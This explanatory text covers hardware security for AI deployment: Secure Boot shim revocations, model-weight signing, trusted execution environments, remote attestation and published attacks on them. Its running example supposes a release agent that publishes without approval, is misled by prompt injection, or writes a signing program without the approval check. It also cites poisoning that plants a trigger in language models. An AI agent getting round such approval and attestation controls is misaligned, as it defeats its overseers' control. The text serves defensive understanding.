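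Hardware can store the minimum allowed version number in fuses. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, a device may run version 10 with a minimum of 7, so its owner can go back to versions 7 to 9 if an update causes trouble. The ROM rejects version 6 even though its signature is valid. Raising the minimum by one burns one more fuse, so a minimum of 3 means three burnt fuses. Ordinary binary numbers would not work, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would require restoring two burnt fuses.

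The counter cannot go down, so a vendor that raises the minimum by mistake has to issue a new version numbered at or above it. With 32 fuses, the minimum cannot rise past 32, and once it reaches that limit the device can no longer block newer versions that turn out to be flawed. Only the ROM burns these fuses, because otherwise an attacker who had taken over the running system could raise the minimum above every existing version and leave the machine unable to start.

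### Eleven forgotten shims

On 16 February 2026, ESET told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, that PCs still accepted 11 old Microsoft-signed shims that anyone could use to bypass Secure Boot. Microsoft was due to revoke the shims on 19 May but did so on 9 June, by adding their hashes to dbx. ESET published the details on 14 July. According to Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026), Secure Boot was easy to bypass for 13 of its 14 years.

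The shims came from Linux distributions, from tools for diagnosing PCs and wiping disks, and from the exam software of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. Any PC that accepted Microsoft's certificate for third-party software was at risk, even if it had none of these products installed. An attacker could bring a copy of a shim and an old boot loader that the shim accepted, both with genuine signatures. One such boot loader, from Oracle Linux 7.1, contained modules designed to load unsigned code.

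CERT/CC notes that the attacker needs administrator rights or another way to change the boot process. A coding agent on a build server may well have such rights, and so would anyone who hijacked it. Secure Boot should still work then, because its purpose is to stop an intruder who fully controls the operating system from installing something that survives a reinstallation.

The underlying cause was that vendors did not update their own copies of the shim's source code when the original project fixed its flaws, and nobody revoked the old copies. SBAT could not help because the shim enforces it, and these shims predate it. The expiry of Microsoft's certificate on 27 June 2026 made no difference either, because Secure Boot ignores the expiry date.

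Windows machines should receive the new revocations automatically, and Linux users can get them through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service. CERT/CC advises administrators to update the accepted certificates and boot programs before the revocation list, because a machine updated in the wrong order may reject its new boot software.

More such shims may exist. A public review process has documented every shim approved since 2017, but according to ESET, nobody can reliably say how many older ones PCs still accept. Other signed tools can also let people bypass Secure Boot. The hardware maker GIGABYTE said in a separate June 2026 CERT/CC note by Sarvepalli that it would withdraw a firmware-update tool it had signed, because some of the tool's commands made this possible.

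### Signed model weights

The company may also want to check the AI model behind its agent. A model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training that determine its responses. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, so somebody could alter the files in between.

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The tool hashes each of a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole bundle. NVIDIA signs model versions in this format. The signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model) together, so swapping any one of them makes the signature check fail. Publishers can sign with an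 ordinary key pair, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity so that the publisher doesn't have to guard a long-term key.

Model signing is much less mature than secure boot. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format in June 2025, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) followed in September with guidance on adopting it in stages. The October release of Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha" on its package page. A 2026 proposal by Sharif to the body that sets internet standards would extend signing to training data records and model outputs, but it is only a draft. Checking signatures is also mostly voluntary, because programs that run models usually load unsigned weights unless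 the operator configures them not to. Many operators also quantize models, storing the weights less precisely to save memory. This changes the files, so the original signature is no longer valid and whoever quantized the model has to sign the result.

Even a perfect signature check would establish only where the weights came from. A developer can read an ordinary program's source code before signing it, but Google (2025) describes a model as an "uninspectable collection of weights". In experiments reported in 2025, about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a mild fault, gibberish after a trigger phrase, in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Sharif cites the finding as applying to models of any size, which goes further than the experiments did. A developer whose training data contained poisoned documents would sign the model in good faith, and every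 later signature check would pass.

A valid signature on the release agent's model means that it is the model its developer published. The developer's safety tests are therefore relevant, since results for one set of weights may not hold for another. But the signed model will still have any tendency the tests missed, such as publishing without approval.

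## Trusted execution environments and the release of keys to verified software

A TPM can withhold a disk key from altered software, but once the key is released, the operating system and its administrators can read it in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A program inside a TEE can use a key that the machine's administrator cannot read.

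AI models need such protection because a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still too immature for running AI models at scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

Running a model on a rented server usually involves three parties: the model's owner, the customer who sends it data, and the server's operator. The owner wants to keep the weights secret from the other two, and the customer wants the same for the data. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs therefore assume an attacker who controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the network, the storage and the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer).

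According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's design should stop an administrator from reading protected memory or copying unencrypted weights from the disk. It does not cover faulty code inside the TEE, physical attacks or side channels (indirect clues to secrets, such as timing). A TEE can help prevent unauthorized actions, but because the operator can switch the machine off, it cannot guarantee that a required action, such as writing to a log, happens.

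### What each design isolates

Intel's SGX protects one part of an application, called an enclave. This leaves little code to trust, but developers have to split their programs into protected and unprotected parts. Early versions also protected only about 128 megabytes of memory, while a language model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Later server chips raised the limit to hundreds of gigabytes. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer chips in 2021, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

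Newer designs protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Existing software runs in such a "confidential virtual machine" with few changes, but a flaw anywhere in that operating system can now expose the secrets.

| Design | What it isolates | What it encrypts | What must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | The enclave's memory | Intel's processor and keys; the enclave's code |
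| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its private memory and saved processor state | Intel's processor, keys and TDX software; everything in the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its private memory and saved processor state | AMD's processor, keys and security firmware; everything in the virtual machine |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The realm's memory outside the chip | Arm's design, the chip's maker and its firmware; everything in the realm |
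| NVIDIA H100 | A GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine | Data travelling between CPU and GPU | NVIDIA's GPU, keys and firmware; the CPU's TEE |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | One or more GPUs attached to a confidential virtual machine | The same, plus GPU memory and data travelling between GPUs | The same, plus switch software on some multi-GPU servers |

GPUs do most of the arithmetic in AI models, so a TEE on the CPU alone is not enough for large models. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protected area to the GPU but still needs a host processor with its own TEE, such as AMD's or Intel's (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). The links are more exposed than the memory, which is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the GPU.

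Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links and the memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes prompts, weights and answers as protected from the CPU through the GPUs. But on the B300 HGX, a Blackwell server with several GPUs, the operator runs the software that configures the switches between the GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer cannot yet verify which version of that software is running or how it has set the routes. Outsiders also find it hard to check NVIDIA's design, because the company leaves many technical details undefined and keeps most components closed, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes.

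### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose an AI developer lets the company run its model on a rented server. The server stores the weights in encrypted form, and the developer keeps the decryption key on its own key server. Before sending the key, the key server needs evidence that the approved program is running inside a genuine TEE. Remote attestation provides this evidence:

1. The program in the TEE creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
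2. The key server sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before.
3. The program passes the nonce and a hash of its new public key to the processor and requests a report.
4. The processor adds the measurement (the hash of the software it loaded), its firmware version and whether debugging is on. It then signs the report with a key that the program cannot read.
5. The key server checks the signature and follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root key. It also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
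6. The key server confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurement with the expected value. It rejects outdated firmware and debug mode.
7. The key server encrypts the model's key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program can decrypt it.

If the model runs on a GPU, the key server needs evidence about the GPU too. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a client program in the virtual machine collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the virtual machine, tied to a nonce from the verifier. The verifier checks this evidence against the expected values and the owner's policy before a key broker releases the model's key.

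Suppose the chip's key is the toy RSA key from the first section (public key 3 and 33, private key 7), the nonce is 12, and the expected measurement is 83. Leave out the program's public key for simplicity. The toy hash adds the nonce and the measurement and takes the remainder after division by 33, so 95 becomes 29. The chip raises 29 to the 7th power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 17. This is the signature. The key server cubes 17 to get 4,913 and divides by 33, which leaves 29. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid, and because the measurement is also the expected 83, the server releases the key.

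If the operator loads altered software, the chip might measure it as 86. The hash and the signature are then both 32. The signature is valid, but the key server does not release the key because the measurement is not 83. If the operator changes the 86 in the report to 83, the hash becomes 29 while the signature still gives 32, so the signature check fails. Resending the earlier, genuine report also fails because the key server has since chosen a new nonce. If the new nonce is 20, the hash is 4, but the old signature gives 29.

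The report should include the program's public key because the operator carries all the messages between the program and the key server. Otherwise, the operator could forward a genuine report and ask the key server to encrypt the model's key to the operator's own public key. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how to include the key of an encrypted connection in the report, so that the report applies only to that connection. In some systems, attackers have found ways to relay reports despite such measures.

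*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that Venice, which resells access to AI models running in TEEs, sends the key for encrypting the answers outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites that key on every request, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this weakness.

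Signing a hardware report for every answer would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes creating a signing key inside the TEE and attesting it once. The program signs later statements with that key, including statements about which weights it used. It hashes the weights only at startup.

### A key for a program that enforces limits

Suppose the company's licence allows 10,000 requests a day. The developer writes a serving program that decrypts the weights, answers requests, stops at the limit and has no command for exporting the weights. If this were ordinary software, the company's administrator could delete the line that checks the limit.

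With attestation, deleting the line that enforces the limit changes the program's measurement, so the key server withholds the key and the modified program cannot decrypt the weights. The administrator also cannot start the approved program and then edit it, because the TEE blocks changes to its memory from outside. The administrator therefore cannot use the model without the limit, provided that the TEE is not compromised and no unencrypted copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

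If the program keeps its count of requests in memory, the administrator can get around the limit by restarting the program, which resets the count to zero, or by running five copies to get 50,000 requests instead of 10,000. Saving the count to disk does not help, because the administrator can replace the file with an older copy.

The key server could keep the count instead. It would release the key for 10,000 requests, after which the program would erase the key and the decrypted weights. A restarted program has a new key pair and cannot decrypt the key server's earlier reply, so it must get the key again from the server, which can refuse until the next day. This assumes that nobody can restore an old copy of the protected memory, but several designs do not prevent an attacker with physical access from doing so. If the program crashes after 3,000 requests, the company also loses the other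 7,000 unless the developer makes an exception.

Whoever controls the key server's rules can get around all of this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the weights' key:

- A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but someone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud provider could also bypass them.
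- The owner's own machine avoids that risk, but the owner then has to build a secure key server that validates reports correctly.
- A key service inside the TEE never lets the key leave it, but is difficult to build. The security levels that the research organisation RAND recommends for the most dangerous models in effect require this option.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model needs to start. They warn that the owner must withdraw approval from old versions of the program. Otherwise an attacker can start an approved version with a known flaw, obtain the key and exploit the flaw, much as attackers could use the old shims to bypass Secure Boot.

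A developer can also deliver a key that needs no live key server. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in phones and similar devices, packages the key as

B = RSAES-OAEP(pk_dev, k_msk ‖ H_app)

Here k_msk is the model's key, H_app identifies the approved program, and RSAES-OAEP is an RSA encryption method. The device's public key is pk_dev, and the matching private key is stored in the chip's fuses, where ordinary software cannot read it. Only that device can open the package, and its secure hardware uses the model's key only for a program that matches H_app. The package works offline, but it contains no expiry date or request count, so the developer would need another mechanism to withdraw the key or limit its use.

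The company could protect publishing in a similar way. The registry would accept packages signed with a particular key, and the company would give that key only to a small program that checks for the release manager's approval before it signs a package. The release agent might write a copy of the program without that check, but the copy would have a different measurement and would not get the key.

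### What attestation does not show

A valid report identifies the approved program but does not show that the program is correct. If the serving program counted a batch of 100 questions as one request, every report would still be valid, but the company could ask a million questions a day.

The AI provider NEAR AI had a flaw of this kind in November 2026. According to Miller, it served models with SGLang, an open-source program that could run data sent to one of its control addresses as code. NEAR AI had never set the administrator's password that should have protected that address. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, to reach that address and run malicious code. The company teemoon, which had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July, flagged the missing password in August but did not notice the proxy's flaw or that the address could run code.

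A measurement also does not show what a program does. To find out, someone has to read the source code, build it and check that the result has the same hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the model's owner builds the program alone and nobody can reproduce the result, the customer cannot rule out that the owner added code that reveals the data.

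Anything left out of the measurement can change a program's behaviour without changing the report. In a confidential virtual machine, the first measurement may cover little more than the start-up firmware, which then has to check or measure the rest. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. The audit, done before WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service launched, found several flaws that compromised the service's privacy. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has patched them.

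*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* examined the route a request takes through Venice. The gateway built its code at start-up instead of running a fixed file whose exact contents appear in the attestation report. Someone could have given themselves administrator access to the TEE without the report showing it. The measured claims also did not cover the serving software or the model weights. The audit still concluded that the attestation gave users substantially more evidence than they would have without it.

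The key server bases its decision on the program's state at launch. As with measured boot, an attacker may take over the running program without changing its measurement, so even a new report may not reveal the attack. If the company ran the release agent inside a TEE, the report could show which program and weights were loaded, but not whether a prompt injection had misled the agent since launch.

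Operators also leave the protections off. HD Moore, a security researcher, planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. After the results came out in November 2026, the reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which serves models only from TEEs. Miller says the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attack also went through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks proper use of the TEE should have stopped the attack. A customer can detect a debug mode only if the attestation report includes it and the customer's software checks for it.

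An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind two physical attacks on TEEs, says in Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that a user can't tell a reputable data centre from "an attacker's basement". The location matters because the manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what their TEEs protect against.

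### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys. Anyone who obtained the root key, whether by theft, bribery or court order, could certify a signing key held outside any TEE and use it to sign a report containing whatever measurement the key server requires. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* concludes that TEEs shift the need for trust from the cloud provider to companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Sometimes the manufacturer also checks the report. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that relies on Intel's attestation service, so a customer whose model runs on Intel processors would trust Intel for both the report and its verification.

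The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects to TEEs in messaging apps that send private messages to a server for AI features. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain that end-to-end encryption helps provide mathematical guarantees that the company running the app cannot read the messages. They question whether TEEs can keep messages private once they are sent to the company's servers. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's phone.

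*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an essay on WhatsApp published by the ACLU, a US civil-liberties group, treats Meta itself as the main threat. It argues that users would not need cryptography at all if they could rely on Meta to protect their messages in all circumstances. Meta could face political pressure or legal compulsion, and a TEE's guarantees often depend on a secret key that the manufacturer burned into the hardware. The essay recommends that people who want AI in their chats run it on their own devices.

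A cloud server without a TEE usually needs the data in readable form, so users have to trust its operator completely. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEEs as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. An operator who wants to read the data then needs the manufacturer's help, a software flaw or an attack on the hardware. With purely cryptographic methods, users wouldn't have to trust either company, but these methods are much slower. *Computation Capabilities of Server-Side Trusted Execution Environments*, a review from Delft University of Technology, describes the industry as having accepted the need to trust manufacturers in exchange for speed.

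The reply is sound if the operator and the chip maker are separate, but Google, for instance, both designs and operates its TPUs, which are AI chips. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google's first confidential TPU system uses AMD's host processors instead of Google's own Arm-based ones. AMD therefore secures the host, but customers still have to trust Google to secure the TPU, and important security details remain unpublished.

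The EFF and the ACLU essay prefer running AI on the user's own device, which protects the user's data but does not help a developer that wants to limit how customers use its model. That developer can either keep the weights in its own data centre, which requires customers to send it their data, or send out encrypted weights and rely on the chip maker.

How much the objection matters depends on whom the key is meant to restrain. The release agent is unlikely to get Intel's or AMD's root key, so faulty programs and unmeasured settings are more pressing concerns for the company. A government bound by an AI treaty, however, might compel a chip maker on its territory to help it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, acknowledges that many people dismiss TEEs for treaties because of their security problems, but finds the reasons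 for using them compelling.

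## Attacks on trusted execution environments through software, firmware and protocols

A TEE can fail even if its manufacturer is honest. Its protection depends on assumptions about how the processor computes, who sets it up, and where an encrypted connection ends, and researchers have found attacks that violate each of them. The attacker is usually someone who controls the server, such as its operator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The attacks described here don't require equipment attached to the server's memory, unlike physical attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

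### Traces of discarded work

Processors save time through speculative execution, which means running instructions before determining whether the program needs them or is allowed to run them. If the program should not have run them, the processor discards the results. But the instructions can still change what is in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can work out what is there by timing its own reads. Chip designers had assumed that software could not observe speculative execution.

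In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) used this effect to read the memory of Intel SGX enclaves. A program outside an enclave normally gets a dummy value when it tries to read the enclave's memory, but an attacker who controlled the operating system could make the read fail in a way that let the processor briefly compute with the real data. The researchers extracted the key that Intel's own enclave used to sign attestation reports, which let them sign a report for any measurement, even one for software that had never run in an enclave.

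Intel updated its processors' microcode (patchable low-level instructions inside the chip) to clear the affected cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. It also issued new attestation keys so key servers could distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. Later processors fixed this leak in hardware.

Researchers keep finding other leaks of the same kind. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes five vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX software, three of which were speculative reads outside the permitted memory. The Hacker News reports three such flaws in AMD's fifth-generation EPYC server processors. Google has blocked attacks between virtual machines in its cloud, but code running inside a virtual machine may still be able to infer data from other programs on the same processor core. A release agent runs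 code it has written, so the company should keep the program that holds the publishing key outside the agent's virtual machine.

### Wrong results at low voltage

SGX encrypts an enclave's memory and checks it for tampering, but its security also depends on the processor calculating correctly. Intel processors used to let the operating system lower their voltage to save power. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues (2020) lowered the voltage just enough to cause occasional errors in an enclave's calculations, and recovered secret keys from the wrong results.

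The toy RSA key from the first section shows how one wrong result can reveal a key. Its public number, 33, is 3 times 11, and the correct signature on 19 is 13. Many RSA programs save time by calculating the signature's remainder after division by each prime factor separately, then combining the two remainders. Here, 13 leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 11. Suppose low voltage turns the 2 into a 5. The combined signature is then 16, because 16 leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 5 when divided by 11.

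The registry would reject this signature, since 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 19 when divided by 33. But the difference between 19 and 4 is 15, and the largest number that divides both 15 and 33 is 3. This is a factor of the public number, so the attacker can now compute the private key. The same method works with a public number of more than 600 digits, because finding a common factor of two numbers is fast even when factoring either of them is slow.

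Intel's updates let a computer's firmware lock the software voltage control, and attestation reports show whether it is locked. A signing program can also protect itself by checking each signature before releasing it. These measures do not rule out voltage faults caused in other ways. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, cites a 2025 AMD brief on such faults in these machines.

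### Fabricked and the empty ownership table

AMD's SEV-SNP does not require customers to trust the motherboard's UEFI firmware, which the server's operator can replace. But that firmware still helps set up the processor. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious firmware could use this role to disable SEV-SNP's protection while the processor reported that everything had started normally.

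SEV-SNP records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory in a table called the Reverse Map Table. When the hypervisor tries to write to a page, the hardware checks the table and blocks the write if the page belongs to a protected virtual machine. The table is stored in the server's ordinary memory, so some of its entries protect the table itself. The Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small separate processor that runs only AMD's signed firmware, fills in the table when the hypervisor turns SEV-SNP on.

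The PSP's writes travel through the Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of an AMD processor. The fabric has one set of routing rules for memory and another for devices such as network cards. The PSP sets the memory rules and locks them. The UEFI firmware sets the device rules, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached, and then sends the PSP a request to lock them. The researchers' modified firmware never sent that request, and the PSP did not check whether the device rules were locked.

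Device rules should not affect a table stored in memory. But the researchers found that the fabric applied these rules first for requests from the PSP, though not for requests from the main processor cores. They added a device rule covering the table's addresses, which sent the PSP's writes to a place where no device existed, and the fabric discarded them. The PSP reported success, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had left there. The entries that should have protected the table were also missing, so the hypervisor could keep changing it.

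The researchers used this access to forge attestation reports. The PSP keeps each virtual machine's measurement in a page that only the ownership table protects against overwriting. The researchers replaced the measurement of an altered virtual machine with that of an approved one, and the PSP signed a report containing the approved measurement. The signature was genuine because they made the change before the PSP signed the report, whereas the operator in the toy attestation example altered a report that the chip had already signed.

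They also turned on debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read and write a virtual machine's memory, after the customer had received a report showing that it was off. Because the debug setting is encrypted, the attacker can only scramble it, which turns debug mode on about half the time. Over 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the virtual machine could not detect the failed attempts. Tom's Hardware gives a 100 percent success rate for the whole exploit. The paper gives that figure for forging attestation, but an attacker can also repeat the debug attack until it works.

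The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-54510. The researchers reported it to AMD in August 2025 after testing it on one Zen 5 server processor. They did not test it on rented cloud machines, partly because faulty firmware could have disabled the machines. AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", but it also lists fixes for three older EPYC series, going back to the 7003. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do, because the providers install the patches, even though they are also the potential attackers.

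A customer's key server should now refuse any report with a firmware version below the minimum in AMD's bulletin. AMD attributes the flaw there to the missing lock check. According to Schlüter and colleagues, checking the lock is not enough, because malicious firmware could set a bad rule before locking it. After locking, the PSP also has to work out again which addresses lead to memory and which to devices. They could not determine whether AMD can correct the order of the routing rules with an update or only with a new generation of processors.

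AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The score includes serious harm to the integrity of customers' virtual machines but none to their confidentiality, even though the researchers could read the memory. It therefore understates the danger to any key stored in that memory.

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, attacked SEV-SNP by changing the addresses of devices inside the chip. This turned the PSP into a confused deputy that wrote values chosen by the attacker. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity when simultaneous multithreading is enabled. This feature lets two programs share a core.

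Checking the firmware version works only if a machine with outdated firmware cannot pass as patched. AMD's chips derive their report-signing key from the firmware version and secrets in the chip, so a machine with old firmware should not be able to get the key for a newer version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed for this key on Milan processors, the EPYC 7003 series. An attacker with the seed could sign reports that list the latest firmware version, whatever the machine was running.

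Schlüter and colleagues could not test Intel's processors for an equivalent of Fabricked. Intel checks the platform's configuration with MCHECK, a closed and undocumented component. An earlier joint review by Microsoft and Intel left out MCHECK, even though the security of everything the review examined depended on that component. Google's reviewers did not have MCHECK's source code. The lack of a known attack on this part of Intel's design is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

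### A virtual machine that changes during a move

Live migration moves a running virtual machine from one server to another, so cloud operators can do maintenance without shutting down customers' machines. For virtual machines protected by TDX, software called the TDX module encrypts the machine's contents on the old server and imports them on the new one. The hypervisors carry the encrypted data but should not be able to read it.

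In a five-month review with Intel, Swidowski and colleagues at Google found that a malicious destination server could read everything. The module checked that debug mode was off when it imported that setting, but the import could pause before it was complete. During the pause, the hypervisor could start the procedure for creating a new virtual machine, and that procedure is allowed to turn debug mode on. The procedure then failed because of another, deliberately invalid setting, but did not undo the change. The import resumed without checking debug mode again. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

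With debug mode on, the hypervisor could obtain the key to the migration data and decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The attacker did not need a second server, because one machine could act as both source and destination. SecurityWeek quotes Google's researchers as saying that a migration can happen at any point in the virtual machine's life. A customer might therefore have checked a valid attestation report and sent in secret data long before the attack.

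Intel (2026) disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-30513, on 10 February and rated its severity at 7.9 or 8.4, depending on the version of the scoring system. It affected TDX modules up to version 1.5.20 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, and up to version 2.0.12 on other Xeon 6 models. The updated module records that an import has started and then blocks the procedure for new machines. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

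The flaw affects only virtual machines that are allowed to migrate. Swidowski and colleagues advise that, until the fix is fully deployed, customers use the attestation report to confirm that migration is off. After that, customers still need a migration policy that requires a patched destination. Otherwise, the operator could move the virtual machine to a server with the old module. The updates that brought live migration and nested virtual machines to TDX also added 34,862 lines of code that customers have to trust.

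### A genuine report on the wrong connection

Even a TEE that works as designed can't protect a secret that the customer sends somewhere else. Customers usually connect through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. In attested TLS, the server also supplies an attestation report, which the client checks before sending any secrets.

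In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker, who forwards its attestation request to a genuine TEE and passes back the report. The report is valid, so the client accepts it and sends its secrets to the attacker. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, note that the attacker can also forward the client's requests to the genuine service, so the answers look normal. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of such attacks.

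The defence is to include something in the report that ties it to one connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of doing this during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They distinguished three levels of binding. Level 1 ties the report to the secret from which both sides derive their keys, level 2 to the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and level 3 to the key that encrypts the data the client sends afterwards. Only level 3 covers the secret that the client wants to protect.

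| Method | What the report includes | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number in the client's TLS greeting | None |
| 2 | A separate random number for attestation | None |
| 3 | A value that both sides derive from the client's greeting (the "early exporter") | 1 |
| 4 | The server's public key | None |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together | 1 |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together | None |
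| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | 1 |

The results in the right-hand column come from *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)* (Sardar, 2026), which also describes a new method that reaches level 2.

What an attacker needs depends on what the report includes. If it includes only a random number from the client, anyone who can get between the client and the TEE can relay it. If it includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. The key-release procedure in the previous section uses method 6, and an operator who only relays its messages cannot read the model's key.

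*TEE Anchor* (2026) treats designs that include the server's certificate as robust and those that include only a nonce as weak. The disagreement is about whether an attacker can get the private key without breaking the TEE. A bug in the program could leak the key, or whoever supplied it could have kept a copy. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) adds poor random numbers as a third possibility. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this exposed a key in attested TLS. A leaked connection key is plausible enough to plan for, but needing one makes the attack harder than the word "relay" suggests.

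CVE-2026-33697 covers this flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that the attestation report was tied to the server's temporary key but not to the connection, so anyone with that key could redirect the client. Sardar and colleagues take the flaw's severity score of 7.5 as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. Their comparison with other vulnerabilities leaves out Intel's migration flaw, which scored higher.

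Oina and Miladinovic describe in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* how Cocos AI's developers moved to a design with level 2 binding. In August 2026 the project published two more advisories, each scored 9.1. One concerned software that could accept a report even if the field meant to tie it to the connection was empty or missing. In September another company, Privasys, abandoned attestation during the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered the designs of Meta's AI service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable.

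Two proposals are competing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. *Application Layer Attestation* (IETF, 2026) would have the client request a report tied to the connection after the normal handshake finishes, and the client could request new ones later. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) keeps attestation in the handshake and adds later checks. Sardar considers the handshake check unnecessary if the later ones are secure, and believes that attestation after the handshake can reach level 3 on its own. Sardar is not neutral, having presented *Application Layer Attestation* at the IETF (2026). A third draft, which put attestation in the handshake, was withdrawn by its authors in July.

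Companies can also add protection without waiting for a standard. Gu and colleagues propose TLSLatch, which attests that the server's part of the key exchange originated inside the TEE and holds back the client's data until that check succeeds. It requires no changes to the application or its TLS software.

### Forged approvals and misdirected keys

If the company keeps its publishing key in a TEE, an attacker who reads the signing program's memory can copy the key and sign any package on any computer. The registry cannot distinguish these signatures from the company's own. Patching the server does not end the attack, because the attacker still has the key. The company has to make the registry reject the stolen key and install a new one.

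An attacker who can write to the program's memory, as Fabricked allows, may be able to disable the check for the manager's approval. The program would then sign unapproved packages, so the attacker wouldn't need to copy the key.

An attacker who can forge attestation can run a program that lacked the check from the start. The key server receives the approved measurement and sends the publishing key to the altered program. In the licensing example, the developer would send the model's key to a program with no limit on requests and a command for exporting the weights. A stolen attestation key is worse, because it lets the attacker forge attestation from any machine until the manufacturer revokes the key or the key server stops accepting it.

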